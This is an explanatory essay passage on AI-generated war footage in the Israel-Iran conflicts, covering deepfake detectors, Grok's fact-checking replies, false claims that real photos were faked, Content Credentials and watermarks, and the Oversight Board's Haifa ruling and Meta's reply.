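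AI-detection scores for war videos can vary widely. In June 2025 Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, examined AI-generated clips of Iranian soldiers thanking Pakistan. The soldiers in one had plastic-looking skin and never blinked, yet the detector Hive Moderation gave it a score of only 57% for being AI-generated. The Express Tribune's *Viral video of Iranian soldiers launching rocket at US military helicopter* reported scores of 99.4%, 75% and 97% from three tools for a 2026 clip of soldiers firing at an American helicopter. Agreement among three tools is somewhat reassuring, but tools trained on similar data can easily make the same mistakes.

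### TRIED and the newest video models

WITNESS's answer to these problems is a framework called TRIED, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection. WITNESS (2025) presents it as a way to judge tools by their real-world effect, with guidance for developers, policymakers and standards bodies. It is closer to a checklist than a ranking. The framework grew out of six principles that anlen (2024) set out, including that developers must keep updating a tool and tell users what has changed, and that users should treat its output as part of a wider verification process. The conference paper *TRIED* calls detection tools "invaluable" but finds them weak on explainability, fairness, accessibility and fit with local conditions.

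WITNESS wants a detection tool to report what kind of manipulation it looked for and where in the file it found it, with a calibrated score and the reason for any uncertainty, such as heavy compression. A score of 73% on its own would not meet that standard. In the Borhan Street case, a result such as "possible AI, but this is a recording of a screen and the model was trained mostly on faces" would have given journalists good reason to look elsewhere for an answer.

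In its submission to the Oversight Board, WITNESS also describes TRIED as a test on material from DRRF cases, and reports that detectors gave unreliable or conflicting results in roughly one third of the cases evaluated. The figure supports the general complaint about detectors' performance on difficult files, but it can't be used to choose a detector because the submission doesn't name the tools or give the number of cases.

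A dataset that WITNESS built with Microsoft and Northwestern University is better suited to measurement. In *The Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS Benchmark for Deepfake Detection*, Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, including Alimardani, describe more than 50,000 images, videos and audio files, along with suspicious media that journalists and human rights defenders had encountered. The dataset is designed to include a modest number of samples from as many generators as possible. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) criticises an earlier test set that covered only eight image generators, half of them versions of Stable Diffusion. A detector can score well on such a set by learning patterns specific to one family of models, then fail on media from a new one.

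It is still unclear how well detectors work on output from the video models of 2026, because the public evidence is mostly single cases. *FAKE Video Falsely Shows Iranian Jets Being Shot Down Over Tel Aviv* (Payne, 2026) reported that in August 2026 a tool gave a score of 99.1% to a video of an Israeli laser shooting down Iranian jets. But that video also had visible faults, and fact-checkers are more likely to publish a high score than an inconclusive one. Such cases show that detectors can still catch some new fakes, but not how many they miss or how often they flag real footage.

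### Asking Grok

Few people in June 2025 had a forensic expert to ask, so many asked Grok, the chatbot built into X. Since March, all users had been able to tag it under posts for free. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) is the main study of its answers. DFRLab collected about 450,000 of Grok's posts in English, Arabic and Spanish from 12 to 15 June and used another AI model, GPT-4.1, to pick out nearly 130,000 about the conflict. Almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification.

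An AI video of a ruined airport, supposedly Ben Gurion, got 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under it 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a community note, a correction written by X users, appeared under the post, 31% of the replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport, or 34% including replies that placed the damage at some other airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute. Some replies quoted the video's text as "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", though its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

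Grok cited the note 67 times when calling the video inauthentic, starting within about a minute of the note's first known appearance. Grok still occasionally got the answer wrong. The improvement came from people who had already checked the video, and Grok was mostly repeating their findings.

Grok often erred by treating evidence that an event had happened as evidence that a video of it was real. Asked about an AI video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, it found accurate reports of Iranian strikes from CBS News and CNN and concluded that the footage appeared real. Grok did better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent, consistently saying in more than 170 replies that it couldn't verify the claim. DFRLab did not collect posts in Persian, so the study doesn't cover how Grok answered Iranians who wrote in that language.

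By the 2026 war Grok had more fact-checks to draw on. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, whose findings ASL19 publishes. There were three on 27 February, 147 the next day, when the war began, and 214 on 1 March. By 8 April there were 560 in total, in 17 languages. Many of the replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab that killed 160 children and five staff. Some users claimed that videos from the school showed old attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan, and Grok cited Factnameh's work tracing key footage to Minab. This is encouraging, but ASL19 looked only at replies that named a fact-checker, so its count can't show how often Grok was wrong when it had no fact-checker to name. The paper also cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers, which can keep their work out of a chatbot's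 answers.

### Real pictures called fake

Convincing fakes also make it easier to deny real evidence, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* reports three DRRF audio cases that Sam Gregory described at an event. In the first, a recording of a politician calling a voter gullible proved real. In the second, the experts could not decide whether a walkie-talkie conversation in which a military leader called for bombing civilians was real. In the third, a politician dismissed genuine recordings as AI.

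WITNESS told the Oversight Board that people had publicly dismissed roughly one third of the genuine videos in recent DRRF cases as AI. Those cases are not a random sample, because a real video that nobody doubts is unlikely to reach the DRRF. The share of all genuine war footage that people dismiss as AI could be far lower than a third, and WITNESS doesn't publish the number of videos behind the fraction. Wojciak and anlen write that the mislabelling of authentic content is rising faster than AI manipulation, but they give no figures for either.

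In *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (March 2026), shirin anlen, who works on detection at WITNESS, and Alimardani describe a newer way of discrediting real pictures, in which people attached technical-looking evidence to false accusations.

The first case concerns photographs that Erfan Kouchari took for a state-affiliated agency after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. An X user who claimed to be a visual effects artist posted coloured "heatmaps" of them, along with output from Gemini and ChatGPT, and said the pictures were very likely AI-generated. A real forensic heatmap marks the parts of an image that look irregular, but Nikos Sarris, a researcher at the verification group MeVer, said these marked nothing meaningful. İlke Demir, who runs a company working on the origins of content, thought AI had made the heatmaps and pointed to their nonsensical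 legend, "Low / High / Map".

Kouchari posted the original and edited versions side by side, predicted that this would persuade nobody, and later deleted the post. The published versions were heavily processed, and anlen and Alimardani accept that AI-based filters can confuse automated checks. Their best evidence is that a second photographer, Hamid Vakili, captured the same scene seconds later from another position. They call this independent corroboration, which slightly overstates it, since both men were shooting for the same picture service. The strike itself is well documented. Amnesty International (2026) investigated it using verified videos and satellite images and found that at least 20 civilians had died, but its findings don't address the disputed photographs.

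The second case involved a real forensic method. On 9 March the New York Times published a photograph of crowds in Tehran after the announcement that Mojtaba Khamenei would be supreme leader. An X account called the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute declared it fabricated and posted an error level analysis. A JPEG loses some detail whenever software saves it. To use the method, an analyst saves the picture again at a known quality and maps how much each part changes, since a patch pasted from another file may change differently from its surroundings. But sharp edges and text also stand out, so the map needs careful reading. FotoForensics' *Frequently Asked Questions* traces the technique to a 2007 conference talk, long before today's image generators existed.

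The account had run the analysis on a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the app's buttons, so the result reflected the screenshot's compression and could not show whether the photograph was real. It also posted a "normal map", which is a graphics tool for lighting 3D surfaces and cannot detect AI. The journalist Craig Silverman calls this sort of thing "forensic cosplay". The thread drew more than 600,000 views. anlen and Alimardani write that many in the Iranian diaspora had already accepted the claim before the newspaper replied, but their only measure of this is how widely the screenshots spread.

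Suspicion of news photographs from Iran also had some basis. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, reported that AI-generated pictures supplied through photo agencies had fooled several newsrooms, including their own at DW. Retouching makes real and synthetic images even harder to tell apart. In April 2026 Donald Trump shared a collage of eight Iranian women who he claimed faced execution. Alimardani (2026), in *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic*, reported that the women were real but that someone had smoothed their photographs until they looked synthetic. A detector could correctly find AI in such a portrait and still lead viewers to conclude wrongly that the woman doesn't exist.

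### The cost of publicising failures

A fair objection is that articles about failing detectors add to the general doubt they criticize. A person who wants to dismiss a video of dead civilians can now quote human rights experts on how unreliable verification is. The Borhan Street case gives this objection weight. If the clip is the one that the BBC and Factnameh confirmed, the Carnegie article made its readers needlessly unsure about genuine evidence.

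Alimardani and Gregory reply that detection tools, despite their flaws, are "still necessary", and that the people who most need them often can't get them. They accept that detection that works only in some cases can add to the confusion. Keeping quiet about the failures would probably be worse. The Niloofar heatmaps persuaded people who had never seen a real one, and one of the few defences against that is to explain publicly what these tools can't do. It would help if such explanations also reported what had been established by other means, which the account of Borhan Street did not.

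Alimardani and Gregory are right that detectors could not settle what was real, but investigators sometimes could, mostly by finding other pictures of the same place, which took time. BBC Persian published its confirmation of the Tajrish video a day after state television aired it. By then 19 days had passed since the strike, far too late to help people in Tehran decide whether to leave.

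## What Alimardani and WITNESS asked of platforms and toolmakers

Checking a finished video can take weeks. Alternatively, the software that makes a video can record how it was made, and much of what WITNESS asks of technology companies depends on such records. WITNESS set out its requests in December 2025, when the Oversight Board invited comments on a fake video of the Israeli city of Haifa.

### The Haifa video

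On 15 June 2025, a Facebook page that called itself a news source and had 161,000 followers posted a video of smoking, ruined buildings with the words "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The user who posted it was in the Philippines. Iranian missiles were hitting Haifa at around that time, but the video was AI-generated. It seems to have started on TikTok, and AFP fact-checkers found a very similar version to be fake. The Facebook post drew more than 700,000 views, and several commenters noticed that the video was AI-generated.

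According to the Oversight Board's decision of 10 March 2026, *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, six users reported the post a total of nine times, and Meta's automated systems never passed it to a human reviewer. A classifier queued it for outside fact-checkers the same day, but they never rated it. This was common because Meta flags more posts than they can review. Meta also applies a fact-checker's rating to identical and nearly identical videos, but the text laid over this one may have prevented a match with the version AFP had checked.

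Meta has three labels for this kind of material. It adds the mildest, "AI Info", automatically when it finds certain metadata in a still image. For video and audio, it relies on users to disclose that they used AI, which someone running a fake news page is unlikely to do. "High Risk" is for digitally altered material that could seriously mislead people on a matter of public importance, and "High Risk AI" is for such material when there are reliable signs of AI. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply those two labels, and nobody had sent them the post.

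One of the users who had reported the video appealed to the Board, complaining that Meta allowed "terrorism acts". The complaint did not make clear whether the user knew the video was fake. When the Board took the case in November 2025, Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) explained that the company removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. Meta's policy staff then looked at the post for the first time and decided too much time had passed for a label to be useful.

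Meta investigated the page only after the Board asked about it. The company disabled three administrators' accounts: one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one because it had the same owner as another disabled account, and one for engagement abuse. Disabling the accounts also removed the page and the video.

### Watermarks and Content Credentials

Content Credentials, which follow the C2PA standard, are a signed record attached to a file. When a camera or program that supports the standard saves a picture, it records statements such as "an AI model generated this" or "someone cropped this". It also computes a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the statements and the hash with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can later use software to check the signature and recompute the hash. If someone changed the picture without recording the change, the hashes won't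 match. An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file builds up a history.

The signature establishes that nobody has altered the record since a particular company's tool signed it, but not that the picture shows what people say it shows. If someone films a monitor, as in the Borhan Street case, a phone with Content Credentials will accurately record that a camera captured the scene, whether the monitor was playing CCTV footage or an AI video.

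These records are easy to lose because they are stored alongside the image data, not in the pixels. A screenshot copies the image without them, and many platforms discard metadata when they process an upload. WITNESS cites an investigation by the news outlet Indicator, which found that provenance metadata was often lost during uploading and sharing, even on platforms that claimed to support it. Some AI tools never add this metadata to the files they produce.

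SynthID, the watermark Google adds to videos from its Veo models, makes small changes to the pixels that people can't see but a matching detector can recognise. Because the pattern is spread through the image, it can survive a screenshot, a crop or ordinary compression, though heavy editing may weaken it too much to read. It is separate from the visible Veo logo that people cropped out of war videos in June 2025. A watermark holds much less information than a signed history, and a platform needs the right detector to read it. SynthID can also identify only the output of tools that use it, so a propagandist can avoid it by choosing a model that adds no watermark.

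A third method is fingerprinting, in which a company computes a code from a picture's appearance and stores it in a database with the picture's history. If someone uploads a copy without its metadata, a platform can compute the code again and look up the record. This works only if somebody registered the original.

These measures probably wouldn't have caught the Haifa video under Meta's rules at the time. The Board didn't name the generator in its decision. If the tool attached Content Credentials, they could have been lost on TikTok or when someone added the text. Even if they had survived, Meta's automatic labelling didn't cover video. A watermark would have had a better chance if the tool added one and Meta could read it. A human reviewer could have recognized the video as AI-generated without either, because implausible white birds flew through it.

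### What WITNESS asked for

Meta develops AI models, builds detectors and runs social networks, so WITNESS's submission to the Board covers work that is often divided among different companies. WITNESS took no position on whether Meta should have removed or labelled the Haifa post.

WITNESS wants Meta, as a model developer, to attach Content Credentials by default to everything its AI systems generate. It also wants ordinary users to be able to attach them to media made without AI. Otherwise people would see credentials mainly on synthetic media, and a photographer would have no easy way to show how a real picture was made.

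Following its TRIED framework, WITNESS asked Meta to test its detectors on the compressed, reposted material that people see, publish the results by region and format, and give independent researchers access. It also asked for a public reverse video search. This might have been its most useful request for the twelve-day war, because most of the fakes were shallowfakes, which have no AI watermark.

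Most of the requests concern Facebook, Instagram and Threads as platforms:

- They should preserve Content Credentials through uploading, editing, screenshotting and resharing, and show them to users.
- Labels should distinguish media that AI generated from media it modified or helped to edit, and should admit uncertainty.
- Meta should publish what triggers a label, how it weighs the different signals, and how often it gets labels wrong.
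- It should restore its partnerships with fact-checkers, particularly in countries where independent checking is weak.
- Users should be able to reduce the amount of synthetic media in their feeds, as TikTok already allows.

Meta can't meet the demand about screenshots with metadata alone, for the reason given above. It would need a watermark or a fingerprint that leads back to the original record. The other requests are feasible but expensive, and WITNESS doesn't rank them by cost or urgency, which makes it easier for a company to adopt the cheaper ones and announce progress.

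WITNESS supports rules like California's AI transparency law, which it says requires platforms to retain provenance data. It objected to a proposed labelling rule in India because human rights defenders feared that authorities would use it to justify takedowns. Under such a rule, authorities could treat any use of AI as evidence of deception, even when an activist has used it to blur a witness's face.

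### Recording how, but not who

WITNESS asks Meta not to embed or keep metadata that links a piece of media to its maker's identity or device. If a woman in Tehran films security forces shooting at a crowd and sends the clip abroad with her name in the file, anyone who downloads it can find her, including the police. Her phone's serial number would be almost as dangerous, because it would connect the clip to others from the same phone, one of which might show her street. Viewers need to know whether a camera recorded the scene and whether someone altered it afterwards, but they don't need her name for either.

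WITNESS warns that authenticity tools can exclude people as well as expose them to surveillance. If newsrooms and courts came to expect credentials, they might distrust footage from people who have old phones or who removed the metadata out of fear, even though these people are often the only witnesses.

One objection is that anonymity also protects liars. The PRISONBREAK accounts posed as ordinary Iranians and the Haifa page as a news outlet. Both would have been harder to run if every file had carried a verified name.

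But this would probably stop fewer deceivers than it seems to. A state agency can obtain phones and false papers, and anyone can remove metadata with a screenshot, so the names that remained would mostly belong to people who had nothing to hide or didn't know the risk. Investigators have also identified deceptive accounts without such data. Citizen Lab connected the PRISONBREAK accounts through their patterns of activity, and Meta found grounds to disable the accounts of the Haifa page's administrators by examining those accounts and their behaviour. The Oversight Board concluded that properly enforcing Meta's rules on accounts and behaviour could have prevented the harm, and that measures aimed at individual posts often fail.

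Investigating accounts carries its own risk, because the platform has to hold information about their owners, and a government may demand it. Still, police would have to get that information from the company, while anyone can read a name inside a public video. WITNESS's position also allows a newspaper to sign its own photographs, since the danger is in requiring people to identify themselves in order to be believed.

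A missing credential doesn't prove that a video is real or fake, and this limit matters more in practice. A credential check can't distinguish a fake made with a tool that writes no metadata from a real clip that was shot on an old phone or had its metadata stripped by a platform. If 50 of 1,000 war videos are AI-generated and 20 of those still carry a record of this, a platform can label those 20 with some confidence. Of the other 980, 30 are fake, or about 3%, compared with 5% of the original 1,000. Viewers therefore learn very little about any one of these videos from the missing record. Some will still assume that a video without an AI label is real, which would have helped the Haifa page.

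Provenance would have helped Iranians under bombardment less than it helps a newspaper with modern cameras and its own website. Although it could have exposed some fakes, it couldn't have confirmed most of the real footage that people filmed on their phones in June 2025.

### What the Oversight Board decided

The Board ruled that Meta should have put a "High Risk AI" label on the post. It agreed that the video did not have to be removed, because it was unlikely to lead to imminent violence. The order had little practical effect because Meta had already removed the page. The case was important for the seven policy recommendations that came with it. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts, but it may reject policy recommendations.

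WITNESS had some influence on the Oversight Board's reasoning. The Board links to the Carnegie article when describing the Evin clip and the blackout's effect on civilians, and it cites WITNESS's comment for the claim that AI-generated media rapidly filled the vacuum the blackout created. These citations are endorsements, since the Board added no evidence of its own for that claim. The Haifa case doesn't supply any either, because an English-language Facebook video about damage in Israel is little evidence of what Iranians saw while they were offline. The Board had only six public comments to draw on, four from Europe and two from the United States.

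The Board repeated an earlier view that preventing people from being misled is not by itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression. It wanted a label because a label leaves the video up and lets viewers judge it. The argument is slightly strained, because the legitimate aim the Board gave for Meta's misinformation rules was preventing physical harm, and it had found that this post was unlikely to cause any. The conclusion is easier to defend if a label counts as extra information and hardly restricts speech. Some members also wanted Meta to show labelled posts to fewer people, which is plainly a restriction.

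The Board's recommendations were weaker than WITNESS's on protecting the maker's identity. They called for more provenance data and more visible credentials, but none included WITNESS's request to leave out the maker's identity and device. The Board also said well-resourced fact-checkers were needed, but did not make this one of its seven recommendations. It was more demanding than WITNESS in asking for a separate rulebook on AI-generated content and clear penalties for users who fail to disclose it.

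Meta replied on 8 May 2026. Khaled Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, described the reply in the blog post *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, which is the source for the last column below.

| Subject | WITNESS's request | Board's recommendation | Meta's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of Meta's AI tools | Content Credentials by default | The same, plus invisible watermarks | Partly implemented |
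| Credentials on Meta's platforms | Preserve and show them | Show them clearly whenever available | Partly implemented |
| Detection | Test on realistic material and publish results | Invest in stronger tools and report performance by language and country | Partly implemented |
| Labels | Explain how someone used AI | Apply the two High Risk labels much more often | Assessing feasibility |
| Rules | Publish how labelling works | Write a separate Community Standard for AI | Declined |
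| Undisclosed AI | No specific request | Publish the penalties | Assessing feasibility |
| Dangerous falsehoods in a crisis | Restore fact-checking partnerships | Stop depending on outside partners to raise the alarm | Already covered, according to Meta |
| Identity in metadata | Keep it out | No recommendation | None |

The Board's preference for more "High Risk AI" labels also partly conflicts with WITNESS's dislike of labels that treat AI as a synonym for fake. The Haifa post is an easy case because AI made all of it and the caption was false. A real photograph sharpened with AI would be much harder, because a prominent warning could lead people to dismiss a genuine event. Four of the Board's co-chairs, including Aswad and Carozza, accepted part of this point in an open letter to technology companies, *Deceptive AI on Social Media During Conflicts is a Growing Threat*. They wrote that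 AI labels "will only go so far", because AI will soon have touched almost everything on social media.

### Money, and what Meta has done since

The Haifa page was eligible for Stars, a programme in which viewers pay creators. Neither WITNESS's requests nor the Board's seven recommendations directly address such payments, although both texts list money among the reasons people make these fakes.

X did address it in March 2026, during the second war, when it began suspending payments to creators who posted AI-generated war videos without labelling them, BBC Verify reported. This could discourage accounts that post fakes for income, and a mistaken penalty would cost someone money without hiding their footage. But X still has to work out which unlabelled videos are AI-generated. The rule also gives state broadcasters and covert networks like PRISONBREAK no reason to stop, because they don't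 need a share of advertising revenue.

In a response to the Board's decision published by WITNESS, Alimardani said Meta's reply would determine whether the ruling had "any real impact", and called provenance, consistent labelling and investment in detection "baseline obligations". Meta's reply was poor by that measure. Mansour called Meta's refusal to write a separate standard a missed opportunity and thought partial implementation was not good enough. Mansour also noted that some earlier recommendations had been under "feasibility" review for more than two years.

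Meta's claim that it already deals with dangerous falsehoods in a crisis is the least convincing part of its reply. Its main example was a list of harmful claims that staff and outside experts review before a critical event. That may help with a scheduled event like an election, but it is less useful for a war that begins with a surprise attack. Meta had activated its crisis protocol for Israel and Iran in June 2025, but its automated moderation continued to use the same models and thresholds.

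Meta has made some progress on labeling video. In a report on its work in Europe in the second half of 2025, it described gradually adding "AI Info" labels to advertising videos that customers make or significantly edit with its own AI tools. Meta knows how those videos were made because its own tools were used. The labeling wouldn't cover a video like the Haifa one, which wasn't an advertisement and was made with other tools.

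On 17 September 2026 the Board ruled against Meta in two more cases. In one, an AI-generated video showed a Scottish councillor making inflammatory remarks about refugees that she had never made. The councillor reported it, and Meta's systems again failed to send it to a human reviewer. After the Board raised the case, Meta concluded that the video needed no AI label, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*. The Board ordered its removal as hate speech. A user had posted the video in November 2025, so the failure to review it predates the Haifa decision, but the Board also judged the rules themselves, calling them "consistently and fundamentally inadequate", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*.

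In March only some Board members had wanted Meta to limit the spread of deceptive AI content, but in September a majority called for more measures to do so and for heavier penalties on accounts that repeatedly share it. The two rulings contained nine new recommendations, and Meta had 60 days to respond. On its page about the other case, *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), Meta promised to carry out the binding part of the ruling within seven days and to answer the recommendations after a review. In late October the page still had no answer.
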